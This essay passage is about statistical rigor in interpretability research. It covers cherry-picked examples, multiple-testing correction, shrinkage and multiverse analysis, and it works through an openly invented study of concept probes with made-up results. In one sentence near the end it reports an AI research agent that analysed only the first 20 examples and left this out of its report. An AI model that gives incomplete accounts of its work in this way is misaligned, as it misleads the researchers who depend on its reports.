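There doesn't seem to be a survey of how often interpretability papers correct for multiple tests or report the concepts that failed. Surveys of related questions suggest that evaluation in explainable AI is often weak. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found that 33% of the explainable-AI papers it reviewed relied only on anecdotal evidence. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), 0.7% of explainable-AI papers report evidence from an evaluation with people.

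Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, and five presented a score such as faithfulness as causal support without saying what would justify this. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common these omissions are. They also report that none of 30 further papers had such a section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether a paper has one.

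### Arguments built on chosen examples

Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking as a pitfall, citing a 2023 critique by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher. Casper objects to papers that argue from one chosen example to the next without a systematic evaluation or a correction for the number of hypotheses. A large network contains so many neurons and combinations of neurons that some will fit an appealing story. He also thinks this habit steers the field towards methods with impressive best cases, when safety depends on the average and worst cases. He does say that examples help readers build intuition, and admits to putting flattering ones in his own opening figures. Researchers can also cherry-pick tasks, by trying several and writing up only the one that worked.

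I think this is right for claims about how common something is or how well a method works, but a single example can be good evidence for other claims. Ronge and colleagues needed only one feature that was active on "coffin" to refute the idea that labels reliably describe features. One well-controlled case can also establish that something is possible. Readers can also learn things from examples that a match share leaves out. If a quarter of a fear probe's detections are wrong, it matters whether the errors are anxious passages or recipes.

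### The dead-salmon paper's advice and its critics

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers first state what they want to explain, on which inputs, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. Let $q$ be a question about the model, $a(q)$ its true answer, $S_e(q)$ the answer according to explanation $e$, and $D$ the error. The quality of an explanation is its expected error,

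$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(a(q), S_e(q))\big].$$

For a linear probe, $q$ could be whether a randomly drawn passage contains fear, and $L$ would be the probe's error rate. The paper recommends that researchers report the remaining error of the best explanation they found. If the best linear probe is still wrong on 30% of passages, fear may not correspond to any direction.

It also recommends that researchers report uncertainty across seeds, datasets and analysis choices, compare their results with null models, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report them all. They don't have to use the notation, but they should be able to answer these questions when asked. The paper acknowledges that a researcher can still choose a task that favours a preferred explanation, but reporting the choice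 at least lets readers treat it as an assumption.

Skipping most of these steps to save compute is hard to justify. Shuffling labels or randomizing one block of the network doesn't require retraining the language model, and bootstrapping can reuse stored activations.

Some researchers think the field needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper argues that many of the better methods, such as probes with limited capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Whether they count as statistical depends partly on how the word is used. Klein's "service" probe, for example, improved when opinions of food and service were no longer correlated in the training data. That change didn't require a p-value, but someone still had to measure the problem to know that it was gone.

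Descriptive statistics of a model can't settle whether a component carries out a step of a computation, because that claim is about what would happen if the component changed. Another view is that explanations should be descriptive statistics, without causal claims. The paper doesn't dispute this view for questions about what activations contain.

Pragmatists would judge a method by whether it is useful. I find the paper's reply convincing, that a test of usefulness without a baseline can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons". For example, the concept vectors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark seem very useful as detectors, but counting words works nearly as well.

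Exploratory work is exempt because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. Casper also wants such work to continue, provided researchers are honest that it is exploratory. The exemption only works if papers label their exploratory parts. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which audits the concepts that networks rely on, labels its first two experiments descriptive and runs hypothesis tests only in the third.

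### An invented study of 24 concepts

The study below and its results are invented. A researcher wants to know which of 24 concepts a concept vector can detect in an open model. She picks ten by hand because she needs them for a monitor, and takes ten nouns from a frequency list by a fixed rule. The other four are meaningless concepts made up of passages she marks at random.

She considers eight layers and five activation thresholds, set to give false-positive rates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. This makes

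$$24 \times 8 \times 5 = 960$$

combinations. For each concept she has 800 passages, of which 160 contain it. The other 640 include near neighbours, such as anxious passages without fear. She splits the passages into halves with 80 positives each, and keeps passages written from the same template in the same half so that the test doesn't reward the probe for recognising a template.

Before running anything, she files a plan that fixes:

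- the concepts, their definitions and the rule that produced the nouns;
- the split, the eight layers and the five thresholds;
- the rule for choosing among the 40 combinations for each concept (the highest F1 in cross-validation on the first half);
- the test, the correction over 24 concepts and the required match share of 50%;
- the control, and the random seed for choosing printed examples;
- what she will do if something goes wrong.

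On the first half she can look at anything she likes. She then freezes one vector, layer and threshold per concept and runs each once on the second half. If a probe is active on $n$ of the 400 test passages and $k$ of them contain the concept, the p-value is the chance of at least $k$ matches among $n$ passages drawn at random:

$$p = \sum_{j \ge k} \frac{\binom{80}{j}\binom{320}{n-j}}{\binom{400}{n}}.$$

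She can keep the probe fixed for this test because its training data did not include these passages. She then applies Holm's correction across the 24 tests.

Instead of splitting the data, she could test all 960 combinations on all the passages, with a Bonferroni cutoff of $0.05/960$. A rough calculation with normal distributions and 80% power suggests that splitting requires about 23% more passages to detect the same effect. The real disadvantage is probably larger, because Bonferroni is too strict for such correlated tests. But splitting gives her match shares that her search didn't inflate, and she doesn't need to remember everything she tried on the first half.

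The correction covers 24 tests because she wants to make a claim about each concept. A study that makes a claim about a broad effect may not need the same correction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether models pass traits on through training data, and doesn't correct for testing several entities. It argues that each entity is one replication of a broad effect, and warns readers not to treat the result for any single entity as significant. Omitting the correction is defensible as long as the paper reports all the entities and doesn't present the best result as a finding.

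### The results, including the failures

To get the control score in the table, she repeats the whole procedure on 20 untrained copies of the model and takes the median match share. A concept meets the criteria if its corrected p-value is at most 0.05 and its match share is at least 50%.

| Concept | Correct / active | Match share (95% interval) | Coverage | Control | Corrected p | Met criteria |
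|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Picked by hand** | | | | | | |
| Anger | 61 / 84 | 73% (62–81) | 76% | 51% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Blackmail | 27 / 38 | 71% (55–83) | 34% | 52% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Deception | 30 / 71 | 42% (31–54) | 38% | 34% | <0.001 | No |
| Envy | 21 / 52 | 40% (28–54) | 26% | 33% | 0.002 | No |
| Fear | 56 / 78 | 72% (61–81) | 70% | 48% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Greed | 14 / 40 | 35% (22–50) | 18% | 31% | 0.11 | No |
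| Guilt | 33 / 59 | 56% (43–68) | 41% | 39% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Hope | 11 / 47 | 23% (14–37) | 14% | 24% | 1.00 | No |
| Loyalty | 10 / 41 | 24% (14–39) | 13% | 26% | 1.00 | No |
| Secrecy | 17 / 45 | 38% (25–52) | 21% | 30% | 0.023 | No |
| **Nouns chosen by rule** | | | | | | |
| Bread | 75 / 79 | 95% (88–98) | 94% | 93% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Bridge | 57 / 76 | 75% (64–83) | 71% | 61% | <0.001 | Yes |
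| Election | 73 / 80 | 91% (83–96) | 91% | 84% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Forest | 68 / 80 | 85% (76–91) | 85% | 82% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Harbour | 67 / 74 | 91% (82–95) | 84% | 88% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Interest | 15 / 49 | 31% (20–45) | 19% | 29% | 0.29 | No |
| Marriage | 59 / 79 | 75% (64–83) | 74% | 58% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Tax | 71 / 82 | 87% (78–92) | 89% | 79% | <0.001 | Yes |
| Trumpet | 72 / 75 | 96% (89–99) | 90% | 95% | <0.001 | Yes |
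| Winter | 69 / 82 | 84% (75–90) | 86% | 80% | <0.001 | Yes |
| **Meaningless** | | | | | | |
| A | 9 / 44 | 20% (11–35) | 11% | 21% | 1.00 | No |
| B | 6 / 38 | 16% (7–30) | 8% | 19% | 1.00 | No |
| C | 13 / 46 | 28% (17–43) | 16% | 20% | 0.60 | No |
| D | 7 / 41 | 17% (9–31) | 9% | 22% | 1.00 | No |

The intervals use the Wilson method,

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

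which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when $n$ is small or the share is close to 0 or 1. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses it for the sensitivity and specificity of language models on medical cases.

Thirteen of the 20 real concepts met the criteria, and none of the meaningless ones did. Without the correction, greed ($p = 0.014$) and "interest" ($p = 0.041$) would also have been significant. Greed's best combination had a match share of 50% on the first half and 35% on the second. The four meaningless concepts averaged 31% on the first half and 20% on the second, so searching for the best combination was enough by itself to raise the first-half share by about 11 points.

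Saying that the probes for deception, envy and secrecy "failed" would be too strong. Their detections were right more often than the 20% expected by chance, though none reached 50%. All three intervals extend past 50%, so the true match share could still meet the criterion for each concept, and more passages would help determine whether it does.

The researcher should report separate success rates for the two groups of real concepts. Nine of the ten nouns met the criteria, compared with four of the ten hand-picked concepts. Yet for most of the nouns, the untrained copies did nearly as well, because the probe needs little more than the word itself. The plan treated a lead of 15 points over the untrained copies as a sign that training had added something. All four successful hand-picked concepts had such a lead, but "marriage" was the only noun that did. The researcher should label this comparison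 descriptive, because 24 tests corrected for multiple comparisons would require at least 479 untrained copies, and the study had only 20.

Readers can use the counts in the table to work out what share of a probe's detections would be correct in their own texts. For example, the fear probe raised 22 false alarms on 320 passages, so if one passage in 1,000 contained fear, about 1% of its detections would be correct.

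### Drawing the printed examples at random

The researcher also wants to show what the probes detect. If she chooses the examples herself, she will probably pick clear ones, so she plans to have a program draw them at random. For every concept, an appendix will list five detections and five passages that the probe missed. The main text will show the first two from each set for three concepts, which the program will also choose.

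Readers can check such examples against the table. If 56 of 78 detections are correct, the chance that five drawn at random are all correct is 18%. If a paper with similar match shares shows five perfect examples for every concept, someone selected them rather than drawing them at random.

The first few items in a file are not a substitute for a random sample, because files are often sorted by topic or difficulty and those items may all be of one kind. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability research, describes an AI research agent that computed a correlation on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in its report. Lan and colleagues recommend random or full slices of the data, together with the negative cases.

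If a particular example is too instructive to leave out, the researcher can add it and write "chosen by hand" in the caption.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

The split removes the bias from choosing layers and thresholds, but a smaller bias returns as soon as someone looks for the best concepts in the table. The highest match shares are more likely than the others to have benefited from luck in the second half. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average of its group, and noisy estimates further than precise ones:

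$$\hat\theta_i = w_i\, y_i + (1 - w_i)\,\bar y, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is a concept's match share, $\bar y$ the group average, $s_i^2$ the sampling variance of $y_i$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true match shares across concepts. To estimate $\tau^2$, she subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance.

The ten hand-picked concepts average 47%, with $\tau$ around 0.18. For blackmail, with 38 detections, $w$ is 0.86 and the estimate falls from 71% to 68%. If the probe had been right on five of only seven detections, $w$ would be about 0.53 and the estimate would fall to 60%. Ranking concepts by their shrunken estimates makes it much less likely that a concept with very few detections will come first.

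The shrunken estimates depend on which concepts are grouped together. If she included the nouns, the average would be 64%, and the estimate for deception would move towards a value that mostly describes words like "bread". Shrinkage also can't correct the bias in match shares from the first half, because the formula assumes that each $y_i$ is unbiased and doesn't account for the 40 combinations behind each one. The table should keep the raw counts and add the shrunken estimates in a separate column.

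### Rerunning the study under all reasonable choices

Her plan fixed many choices that another researcher would have made differently. To see how much these choices matter, she can rerun the study under every combination of reasonable alternatives, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Suppose she considers two ways of reading tokens, three ways of computing the direction, three models to judge the labels and two mixes of near neighbours. That gives $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ versions. In each version, she chooses layers and thresholds again on the first half and tests on the second.

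For each concept, she reports the range of match shares and the number of versions that met the criteria. In this invented example, fear meets them in all 36 versions, guilt in 21 and deception in nine. The table lists guilt as a "yes", but a colleague who made slightly different choices could easily have reported a "no". The preregistered version remains the main result, since otherwise she could choose whichever version she preferred.

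Getting the finding in 21 of 36 versions doesn't mean it has a 58% probability of being true. The versions share the same passages and the same model, and the fraction would change if she added three more ways of computing the direction. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that a multiverse analysis assumes that every pipeline in it is correct. Among the 70 brain-imaging teams, four had analysed two of the hypotheses with a model that didn't properly separate the effect of interest from general brain activity during the task. Including such an analysis adds an error to the results and doesn't test whether they are robust to reasonable choices.

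Intervention results also depend on the settings researchers choose. Researchers often check an SAE feature's label by steering that feature alone at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) varied the strength in Qwen3-1.7B and compared single features with sets of features steered together and with matched random directions. Testing combinations that the usual check omits changed the labels. One feature's apparent peak in effect at a moderate strength came entirely from the model breaking down.

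Researchers can list only the alternatives they think of, and AI agents may help them find more. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varies the language model and the prompt to generate many independent analyses of the same hypothesis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises experiments by Bertran and colleagues in which such agents disagreed about as much as human analysts do. About a third of the 1,120 analysis choices recovered from their work fell outside a fixed list of categories, and in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

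In the same experiments, the results depended on which language model ran the analysis and which persona it was given, even among runs that passed a check for sound methods. A researcher could therefore request 100 analyses that pass such a check and publish only the most convenient one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* warns of this selective reporting, and the remedy is to publish all 100. If the researcher in the invented study prefers one of her other 35 versions to the planned one, she needs new passages to test it, because she has already used the second half 36 times.
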